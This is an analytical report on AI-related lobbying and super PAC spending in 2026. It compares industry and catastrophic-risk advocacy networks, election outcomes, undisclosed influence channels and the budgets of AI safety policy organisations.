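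The network has also supported politicians who work on issues other than catastrophic risk. Manny Rutinel helped design Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination in automated decisions. One Public First advertisement praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's safety online. Counting all of the network's money as spending on catastrophic risk would therefore overstate what that cause received.

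The article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted also found more agreement between the two networks than their advertising suggests. Both accept some rules, including protections for children, and one of their main differences is over preemption. They have also supported the same candidates. In the Republican primaries, Leading the Future spent $473,000 on Representative Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, and Public First spent $808,000.

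The smaller groups are harder to classify:

- Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives formed in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, has backers who include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. It belongs with the groups concerned about AI harms in general. In October it began a campaign against both Democrats and Republicans with AI industry support, as Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported.
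- You Can Push Back gets its money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen but works mainly on AI regulation.
- Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that spent on Republican Senate candidates. One of its advertisements promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. That message is closer to Leading the Future's position than to Public First's.

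### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI developers. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target and began advertising against him in December 2025. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 primary effectively decided who would hold it.

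Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in support of him vary with what they include. FEC records show $13.2 million from Public First, while Stan and NDTV Profit both give about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules. Adding that to Leading the Future's $8.2 million gives about $27 million, which is consistent with White's (2026) figures in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. She gave a combined $105.6 million for three races, and subtracting her figures for the other two leaves about $27 million for this one.

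Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. The side that wanted stricter rules lost despite spending more than twice as much as the industry network.

That comparison leaves out the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed to help Lasher. Adding it to the $8.2 million spent against Bores gives $18.2 million, nearly as much as the $19 million spent for Bores. Lasher was also the favourite, according to Rogelberg, and might well have won if neither AI network had taken part.

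Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. He also said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. Congress will not have Bores's expertise in AI, but Lasher would probably vote on it much as Bores would have.

The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to politicians. He said Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect support. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political money, made a similar argument before the vote, according to Michigan Public's *An AI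 proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She said one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but the winning side would use the result to influence other candidates.

The campaign may have been meant to frighten politicians, but it also had drawbacks for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees were angry about the race, and Brockman later withdrew his second gift. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. NDTV Profit reported that the race also mobilised supporters of AI safety rules. Also in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

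### How much the networks spent by election day

AI super PACs of every kind had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, according to White's analysis of FEC filings. About $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans, though much of the Democratic share went to contests between Democrats.

The post-election totals for the two main networks, at least $54 million for Leading the Future and $63 million for Public First, add up to about $117 million. White's $79 million also covers smaller groups, so her count leaves out at least $38 million of the networks' claimed spending. Some of that went to state races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship. Transfers to other committees and the nonprofits' advertising may account for more of the gap.

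Public First is the smaller of the two networks in the FEC records, although by its own account it is larger. The October records are a better basis for calculating the ratio between them because they apply the same definition to both networks on the same date.

Neither network was large by the standards of that election. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone gave more than $445 million.

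### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, 41 of whom won, with two races still undecided, and Public First supported 17, 10 of whom won, according to NDTV Profit. These win rates of 85 and 59 percent are poor measures of influence, because a group can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway.

Fairshake's spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money supported candidates who lost.

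Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats during the general election. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the two AI networks' spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general elections. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win may still earn that politician's gratitude, but the victory is not evidence that the money won the seat.

Contested races are a better test. The table lists some races with AI money on at least one side. The figures come from White, Stan and Sledge's FEC data, and the results come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

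| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future's side | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
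| Florida 25th district | $309,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) from Public First | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won |

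Republicans lost six of these seven races, whichever network had supported or opposed them, so a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted that the president's party usually loses midterm seats and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The national swing explains much of the pattern in these races, though Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

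The loss in South Carolina is the hardest to dismiss, because Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's side, mainly through a new super PAC called Building the Future, spent more on Graham than on any other general election candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The race suggests that several million dollars of AI money could not save a weak candidate in a bad year, and the money may have given Andrews a line of attack.

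Public First had less success in close general elections than its 10 winning candidates suggest. It spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whose difficult race was the March primary, which she won narrowly. Wiener won his San Francisco seat after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Its clearest success in the general election was Rutinel's victory over a sitting Republican, although he also benefited from the swing to his party.

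Some winners may disappoint the network that helped them. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who received the most from Leading the Future, called for federal guardrails on AI. Both networks ran advertisements for Donalds in Florida, and he ended up supporting state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed.

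## Political influence that disclosure reports leave out

Lobbying reports and campaign finance records cover only some of the ways the AI industry and catastrophic-risk advocates try to influence AI policy. A gap in the records distorts the ratio between the two sides only if it hides a larger share of one side's effort. For example, if both sides spent twice what they report, the ratio would stay the same.

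### Totals without issues or positions

Lobbying reports do not break down spending by issue or state a position on bills. Nvidia's reports list chip export bills, but they do not show how much the company spent lobbying on them or whether it wanted them to pass.

Comparing total reported spending makes the lobbying imbalance between technology companies and catastrophic-risk advocates look larger than it is. Much of a technology company's lobbying concerns tax, government contracts or children's safety, and some of it may favour catastrophic-risk measures. A nonprofit that works only on AI risk has little else to lobby about, so nearly all of its reported spending belongs in the comparison.

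### Advisers who do not register

Shadow lobbyists are paid to help clients influence the government but do not register. The law allows this if they stay below the 20 percent threshold for time spent lobbying, and they track that time themselves. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) explains that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the reports that organisations file but has no duty to look for people who should have filed and did not.

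The political scientists Tim LaPira and Herschel Thomas tried to count the people who work to influence policy but report no lobbying. They drew a random sample from a commercial directory of people in government relations, then had students look up each person's past and present jobs (LaPira 2013, *How much lobbying is there in Washington?*). Of those whose work was to influence policy, 52.3 percent had reported no lobbying in 2012, with a margin of error of 5.1 points.

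LaPira then assumed that an unregistered person costs as much as a registered one, about $270,000 a year. If registered people are 47.7 percent of the total, true spending is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 times what the reports show. LaPira estimated total spending for 2012 at $6.7 billion, compared with $3.3 billion disclosed. The margin of error alone puts the multiple anywhere from 1.9 to 2.3. Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016) mentions estimates of up to three times the reported sum, but readers can check the method behind LaPira's estimate.

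The assumption about cost is the weak point. An adviser who actually stays below the 20 percent threshold probably costs a client less than a full-time lobbyist. Some of the missing money may also be in the reports already. D'Este and colleagues tracked former members and staff of Congress who joined lobbying firms without registering, and found that a firm's reported lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when one of them arrived. Unregistered hires with no experience in Congress had no comparable effect. The reported totals therefore included at least some of the money the former officials brought in, even though the count of lobbyists left them out. This makes doubling the reported figures a better guide to the number of people than to the amount of money.

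The increase was about as large as the effect of a registered lobbyist of median skill. Either the unregistered people achieved this in a fifth of the time, or many of them broke the 20 percent rule. The practice is nicknamed the "Daschle exemption", according to ProMarket. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined a law firm as a policy adviser, and its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. He registered as a lobbyist in 2016.

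Max Rose, a former Democratic congressman, advises Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, while appearing on television for a veterans' group and writing op-eds that defend technology companies. Goldstein (2026) found in *Vets for AI* that neither the broadcasts nor the op-eds disclosed his AI role. Advising a super PAC and writing op-eds are not lobbying contacts, so Rose does not have to register as a lobbyist for either.

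It is unclear which way this gap biases the ratio. The industry can afford to hire more former officials, so it probably has more unregistered staff and unreported spending. But a larger share of the risk advocates' work may go unreported, because a nonprofit researcher who briefs congressional staff a few days a month can fall below the 20 percent threshold, and a small group's spending can fall below the threshold for registration.

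The records may also miss more work on export controls than on bills, because the Commerce Department sets most chip export controls by regulation. LaPira found that people who had worked in executive agencies were less likely to register than those who had worked in Congress, and he suggested that many do not think of influencing a regulation as lobbying.

### Advertising and paid supporters

Lobbying totals under the LDA definition leave out grassroots advertising, and an organisation that only advertises may never need to file a lobbying report.

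Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, advertises heavily and describes the more than 500,000 people on its mailing list as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that its sign-up advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026, or a little over a dollar per person. In these ads, the group asked people to help the United States "beat China". Common Dreams reported that the group wants Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt state AI laws, but the line "Congress must act now" in one ad might also appeal to someone who wants stricter rules.

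Brad Carson of the rival network Public First called the list "vaporware". He has an interest in saying so, but he may have a point, because signing up takes little commitment. The list may still be useful, because a politician finds it easier to dismiss a few rich donors than half a million names. The cryptocurrency industry built a similar organisation, which graded candidates and took supporters to the Capitol.

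### Influencers and false accounts

Build American AI has also paid social media influencers. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that marketing agencies offered $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat to Americans. One influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers labelled an April post as an advertisement without naming the sponsor, and the post was later updated to name Build American AI. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given the group no money or other support, although OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

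Other campaigns are harder to attribute. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The shortened links in their posts passed through a tracking address that the article connected to Urban Legend, a company that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. At least two dozen of the campaigns concerned AI, but only one post named Build American AI.

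The links point to the agency but not to its clients. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so a group whose backers include OpenAI's president probably did not pay for all of them. Three articles urged caution about AI, so someone concerned about AI risk may have used the same service.

Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked Build American AI to accounts that posed as ordinary users. An account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X ten days after the group filed its founding papers in July 2025, and at first posted generic jokes. In October it began arguing about AI with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed sceptic who had started posting about AI the same day and said he had quit his job to warn people. Build American AI later said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. An invented opponent costs almost nothing and can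 make real advocates of AI rules look foolish, so even a complete count of spending would leave out most of the effect.

Hundreds of fake accounts also promoted Nvidia and attacked export controls, according to Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which traced them to an Israeli influence operation. The posts helped Nvidia, but that does not prove Nvidia paid for them.

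Almost all of these campaigns favoured the industry's position, so leaving them out makes the imbalance look smaller than it is. However, the people who uncovered them were mostly investigating the industry, and similar campaigns by risk advocates could have gone unnoticed.

### Nonprofits with unnamed donors

In election spending, catastrophic-risk advocates have hidden more of their donors than the industry has. The industry's Leading the Future must name the donors to its main super PAC, but Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its own. FEC filings show that the nonprofit gave $24.3 million to three super PACs (Koltai 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). If Public First Action kept Anthropic's gifts out of elections, as Anthropic required, the $24.3 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify.

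Anthropic's $40 million is public because the company announced it. That is about seven times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, so a count based only on lobbying reports omits most of what the company spent to influence AI policy. Much of the omitted money supported stricter rules.

On the industry side, the main unknown is how much money Build American AI has received. Transformer found that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, but other donors may have given much more.

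Critics have also accused catastrophic-risk advocates of running a false grassroots campaign. Humans First, a group with a conservative image, organised a national day of protest against data centres. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* claims that a small network of effective altruists in San Francisco created and funded the group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members work on AI risk. The Dossier reports that a New Republic columnist replied that activists had started the group to reach conservatives and then handed it over to them. They disagree about whether this was deceptive, but both say that the founders came from outside the conservative movement.

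Jordan Schachtel, who writes The Dossier, has a stake in the dispute. Model Republic reports that he advises Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and that some of the influencers promoted his articles.

### Payments through two new companies

Super PACs must disclose whom they pay as well as who funds them. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that monitors election spending, complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's two affiliated super PACs had concealed the real recipients of more than $10.5 million.

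Think Big, the Democratic arm, had sent 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission, the Republican arm, had sent 94.4 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television advertisements, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

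A real contractor may hire other firms to do some of the work, but the complaint argues that these two companies were only extensions of the super PACs. If so, the super PACs would have had to name the firms that did the work. Even if these allegations are correct, the arrangement would hide only who made the advertisements. It would not change the spending totals or bias the comparison.

The complaint also helps explain why estimates of Leading the Future's funds differ so much. It lists $75 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, plus $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, for a total of about $125 million. Goldstein gives a total of $75 million. The higher total may count the same $50 million twice, because FEC records can list a partnership's gift under both the firm and its partners, and the firm's $50 million exactly equals the two men's combined gifts.

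The lower figure also fits the cash records. The main super PAC had $31 million left in July and, according to Koltai, had paid out only about $52 million by November, so it cannot have raised $125 million by the spring. The larger total probably counts $50 million twice.

### Think tanks and academics

Companies can influence policy by funding research, without making a lobbying contact. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. Many of the experts available to advise governments therefore have financial ties to the industry, though this doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

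Some policy groups are barely separate from a consultancy. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was previously a spokesman for the Digital First Project, and congressional committees and the White House quoted him in that role. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the project was not a legal entity but part of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) set up by a vice president of the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory. In 2022 and 2023, American Resolve took in about $1.05 million from undisclosed donors. It paid Targeted Victory $544,000, or 82 percent of its spending. These sums are small compared with Meta's lobbying budget, but they funded advocacy that appeared independent.

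Funders concerned about catastrophic AI risk have supported think tanks on a much larger scale than that. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so outsiders could trace this money more easily than donations to a 501(c)(4), but none of it would appear in lobbying totals.

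Leaving out research money understates the resources of both the AI industry and catastrophic-risk advocates. The omitted share is probably larger for the advocates, because their donors put so much of their money into research.

### Jobs in government and industry

Lobbyists must list their earlier government posts, but these records show only part of the movement from government into lobbying. ProMarket cites a GAO estimate that 21 percent of reports may have left out at least one such post. In LaPira's sample, 41 percent of former federal employees who worked to influence policy had not registered as lobbyists.

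D'Este and colleagues estimated that registered former congressional officials could explain 24 percent of the growth in lobbying firms' revenue, and unregistered ones, whom disclosure reports leave out, about 5 percent. The study's data did not cover companies' own staff, such as Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House lawyer who became OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

Lobbying reports do not show when people move from industry into government. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, who had recently been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a White House adviser on AI. Someone in that position can influence policy every day without making a lobbying contact. Catastrophic-risk advocates also hire from government, and two former members of Congress founded Public First. But the industry has more jobs to offer and pays better, so leaving these moves out of the reports probably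 makes its advantage look smaller than it is.

### Fellowships that place staff in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the programme. Critics told Politico that such funding shifted lawmakers' attention from present harms to speculative disasters, and that the resulting rules might protect leading AI companies from competition.

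The criticism of externally funded fellowships is partly justified. A fellow can see drafts and give advice that a lobbyist could not, and her salary does not count as lobbying spending. However, she answers to the politician or official she works for, who can ignore her advice, and knowing who pays her is not enough to know what she recommends.

Politico also reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Leaving out fellowships probably understates the capacity of risk advocates more than that of the industry, because a few dozen people are a much larger addition to the advocates' workforce.

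### Direct access to the White House

When a chief executive discusses AI legislation with the president, the company discloses only what the meeting cost, so its reports may show almost no spending on some of the most valuable lobbying.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

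Catastrophic-risk organisations also want outside audits, so the accord was not simply a victory for opponents of safety measures. But a voluntary agreement suits the companies better than a law would, because they can abandon it without penalty. The companies' access may not be the reason the accord is voluntary, since Trump had already backed preemption of state AI laws and may have preferred a voluntary agreement anyway.

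Leamer was reportedly at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption in November 2025. His presence is evidence that he had access, but it doesn't prove that he changed Trump's mind.

Spending figures understate the industry's influence in this case, because the accord was a public agreement between six companies and the president and included no nonprofit. Anthropic's position is less clear, since it had negotiated with the same administration for part of the summer over export controls on its own models.

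## The staff and budgets of catastrophic-risk policy organisations

The nonprofits that lobby for catastrophic-risk measures are small, and several are only a few years old. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has one of their biggest lobbying teams, spent $2.59 million in total in 2024. Meta spent more than twice that on federal lobbying alone in the third quarter of 2026.

The table lists the best-known groups. Each lobbying total covers several quarters, so it is not comparable with the companies' annual figures. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

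| Organisation | Main work | Legal form | Annual budget and staff | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbying, some research | 501(c)(4) | $2.59 million, 8 employees (2024) | $1.8–2.8 million, April 2024 to January 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Research (charity), lobbying (fund) | 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) | – | Registered since September 2023 |
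| Future of Life Institute | Grants, research, campaigning, lobbying | 501(c)(3) with its own 501(c)(4) | – | About $450,000 through March 2026 |
| Encode | State and federal lobbying | 501(c)(4) | – | $90,000 in three reports |
| Secure AI Project | State lobbying | US nonprofit | – | – |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Public campaigning, lobbying | US nonprofit | – | Filed a report in January 2026 |
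| ControlAI | Public campaigning, lobbying | UK nonprofit | – | – |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research on AI governance, public campaigning | 501(c)(3) | – | – |
| PauseAI US | Grassroots campaigning, lobbying | US nonprofit | Over 15 local groups (2025) | – |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | US nonprofit | – | – |
| GovAI | Policy research | UK-based nonprofit | 32 full-time research posts (2025) | – |
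| Center for AI Policy (closed in 2025) | Lobbying | 501(c)(4) | 10 staff (2025) | About $532,000, 2024 to mid-2025 |

### What Americans for Responsible Innovation does with its money

In 2024, ARI spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying, $542,000 on policy research and, by subtraction, about $180,000 on communications. It spent the remaining half a million dollars on management and fundraising. These figures are based on its Form 990, the annual tax return for US nonprofits, republished on the website Siviq.

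Salaries are a large part of the cost. Three of ARI's eight employees earned more than $260,000 each, and the highest paid, a senior vice president for government affairs, received $463,000. Companies will pay such salaries to people who know Congress well, so a nonprofit that wants to hire them has to pay close to that. ARI's president, Brad Carson, who later co-founded Public First, worked ten hours a week without pay.

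ARI's 2024 spending of $2.59 million is a better measure of its capacity than its revenue of $5.24 million. Of that revenue, $3.1 million was in pledges that donors had restricted in some way and had not yet paid. At the end of the year the group had about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for five or six weeks at its 2024 rate of spending.

Only part of that sum counts as lobbying under the LDA. In October 2024, ARI reported $230,000 in lobbying for the third quarter (U.S. Senate, 2024). At that rate it would have reported about $690,000 for the nine months from April to December, or 27 percent of its spending for the year. Comparing the whole budget of such a group with a company's lobbying total would overstate the nonprofit's lobbying by a factor of three or four.

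ARI's cumulative total is less certain. Legis1 reports that ARI spent $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and January 2026, and lists $980,000 in payments to three outside firms. If Legis1 counted those payments twice, the correct total is $1.83 million.

The two sets of records also differ on payments to Navigators Global. ARI's tax return shows that it paid the firm $240,000 for lobbying in 2024 alone, but Legis1 found only $140,000 over the whole period. The firm may have done work that falls outside the LDA definition of lobbying, or Legis1 may have missed a report. ARI also paid the law firm DLA Piper $118,000 for "advocacy & policy" consulting, which it did not classify as lobbying.

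### Lobbying by the other groups

The Future of Life Institute has hired the law firm Dentons to lobby for it, and Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists a total of about $450,000 through March 2026. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three reports for Encode, which works on a wider range of AI harms. More than half of that probably comes from one quarter, because U.S. Senate (2025) records include a $50,000 report for April to June 2025 that appears to be Encode's.

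The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress until it closed in 2025, did all its lobbying in-house, with three registered lobbyists. Legis1 found that the center reported spending $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $531,720 since the start of 2024. The total comes from eight filings for six quarters, so it may count a corrected report twice.

Together these four organisations reported between $2.9 million and $3.9 million, and ARI accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. The total for the field is higher, because this sum leaves out the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and several smaller groups.

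The total depends heavily on whether ARI counts as a catastrophic-risk organisation. The mission statement in its tax return describes a governance framework that "protects the public from harm while continuing to foster innovation" and does not mention catastrophe, and ARI also works on present harms. But it lobbies on some of the same risks as the narrower groups, including the use of AI to make biological weapons, and shares funders with other organisations in the field. Including it seems right. A stricter definition that excluded it would leave about $1.1 million for the other three.

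Some groups hardly appear in federal records because they work in the states. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 in California and worked with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the Secure AI Project and Encode hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, and describes donations, lobbying and public campaigns in Republican-led states.

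One of the field's funders also lobbies. According to Legis1, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister body of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 for the same outside firm. Both list the same four lobbyists, and neither gives a subject. The money could be unrelated to AI, since Coefficient Giving also funds global health and other causes.

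### Growth since 2023

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's registration took effect in September 2023. ARI also began in 2023 and spent $23,000 that year. It spent more than a hundred times as much in 2024, but the increase is that large mostly because it had barely started operating in 2023. The AI Policy Network, which concentrates on national security risks from very advanced AI, started lobbying in early 2024. The Alliance for Secure AI launched in mid-2025.

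The number of groups that lobby has clearly risen, but it is harder to say how much each one has grown. If ARI's reported lobbying spending to January 2026 totalled $1.83 million, it averaged between $260,000 and $305,000 a quarter, which is 14 to 33 percent more than the $230,000 it reported for the third quarter of 2024. If the total was $2.81 million, the average was between $400,000 and $470,000, roughly double the 2024 figure.

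In January 2026 ARI added a fourth outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. Legis1 noted that the firm's two lobbyists on the account were registering federally for the first time and had never worked in Congress.

By far the largest increase in 2026 came from the Public First network, which raised about $80 million, roughly thirty times what ARI spent in 2024. If that money is counted, the field's funding multiplied within a year, largely because Anthropic funded the network.

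### How much lobbying a charity may do

A 501(c)(3) charity may not devote a "substantial part" of its activities to lobbying, and the law does not say how much is substantial. Most charities can avoid that uncertainty by choosing a fixed limit under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000;
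- 15 percent of the next $500,000;
- 10 percent of the next $500,000; and
- 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million for the whole calculation.

For a charity that spends $20 million a year, the first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000 of lobbying. The remaining $18.5 million would allow another $925,000, for a total of $1.15 million, but the ceiling reduces this to $1 million. The charity may spend no more than a quarter of that, $250,000, on grassroots lobbying.

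| Charity's annual spending | Most it may spend on lobbying | Share of its spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity's lobbying limit stops rising once its annual spending reaches $17 million, so further donations can pay for more research, grants or education but not for more lobbying within the limit. Even the richest charity in the field therefore could not spend as much on lobbying in a year as OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026 without paying a 25 percent tax on the excess. A charity that exceeds its limit by more than 50 percent on average over four years loses its tax-exempt status.

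The limit is less restrictive than it sounds because the tax code defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, so a charity can ask the Commerce Department to tighten chip export controls without using any of its allowance. It can also publish a balanced analysis of a bill, or give technical advice when a congressional committee asks for it in writing. State lobbying and grassroots advertising do count against the limit.

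On the public record, the ceiling of $1 million a year does not seem to be what limits the field's lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's $450,000 covers several quarters and is far below the ceiling. Even if its state and grassroots work cost the same amount again, it would still be under the limit. Any charity that wants to do more can also set up a 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have both done.

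Finding money for the second organisation is the harder problem. Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) from their taxable income. Many foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants) and company matching schemes cannot or will not give to one. A charity may grant it some of its own money, but any grant that pays for lobbying counts against the charity's lobbying limit.

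### Researchers and advocates

Most people who work on AI governance in the United States do research. The main published estimate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. In 2025 he used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

He sorted people by job title, counting "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy. He split managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He left out people who work on technical AI safety, government employees, most professors, and organisations that mainly recruit or raise funds. He also left out anyone who opposed all coordination on AI, but did not require people to be especially concerned about catastrophe.

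Green-Lowe did not publish his list. Some of the organisations on it prefer to look like general think tanks, and he expected a public list to distract from his argument, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to ask. Nobody can therefore check the count without doing it again. He also had an obvious interest in the result, since he was trying to persuade donors to pay for more advocacy. Still, his choices did not all favour his case:

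- He excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities. Treating them as researchers would have raised the ratio to about 4.0.
- He excluded UK organisations. GovAI had 32 research posts, Apollo Research 20 and the Center on Long-Term Risk 12, and much of their work applies to US policy. Adding just these three gives 4.8 researchers per advocate.
- He excluded the ten people at his own organisation, which was about to close. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1.

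A former colleague of his thought five to one more realistic, which is about what the count gives with the British groups included.

A more serious difficulty is that many researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that each researcher spends a tenth of the working week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a specialist. That changes the count to about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. Both assumptions are guesses. Counting people by job title also misses differences in influence, since a well-known expert may well achieve more in one committee briefing than a junior lobbyist does in a month.

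Advocacy organisations also do research. During the Center for AI Policy's last normal week, its staff finished estimating what its model law would cost and had just published a detailed report on AI agents, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. The staff wrote both to help persuade Congress.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later essay, gives Green-Lowe's 3.6 figure as the ratio for "US AI safety", but his count covered only governance. Advocates would be a much smaller minority if technical researchers were included. The figure also dates from early or mid-2025, before Public First existed and before the Alliance for Secure AI did most of its work, so the ratio could be quite different today.

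The pattern may continue for a while because of how people enter the field. In 2025 at least ten fellowship programmes trained people for research on AI safety or governance, but none trained people specifically for advocacy. Most advocates already had ten or more years of experience.

### Where the money comes from

A few very rich people supply much of the field's money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth several hundred million dollars in 2021.

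Even fewer funders will pay for lobbying. In 2025 the public grant records of the main AI safety funders showed this for 501(c)(4) groups:

| Funder | Public support for 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | A large contribution to ARI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and others |
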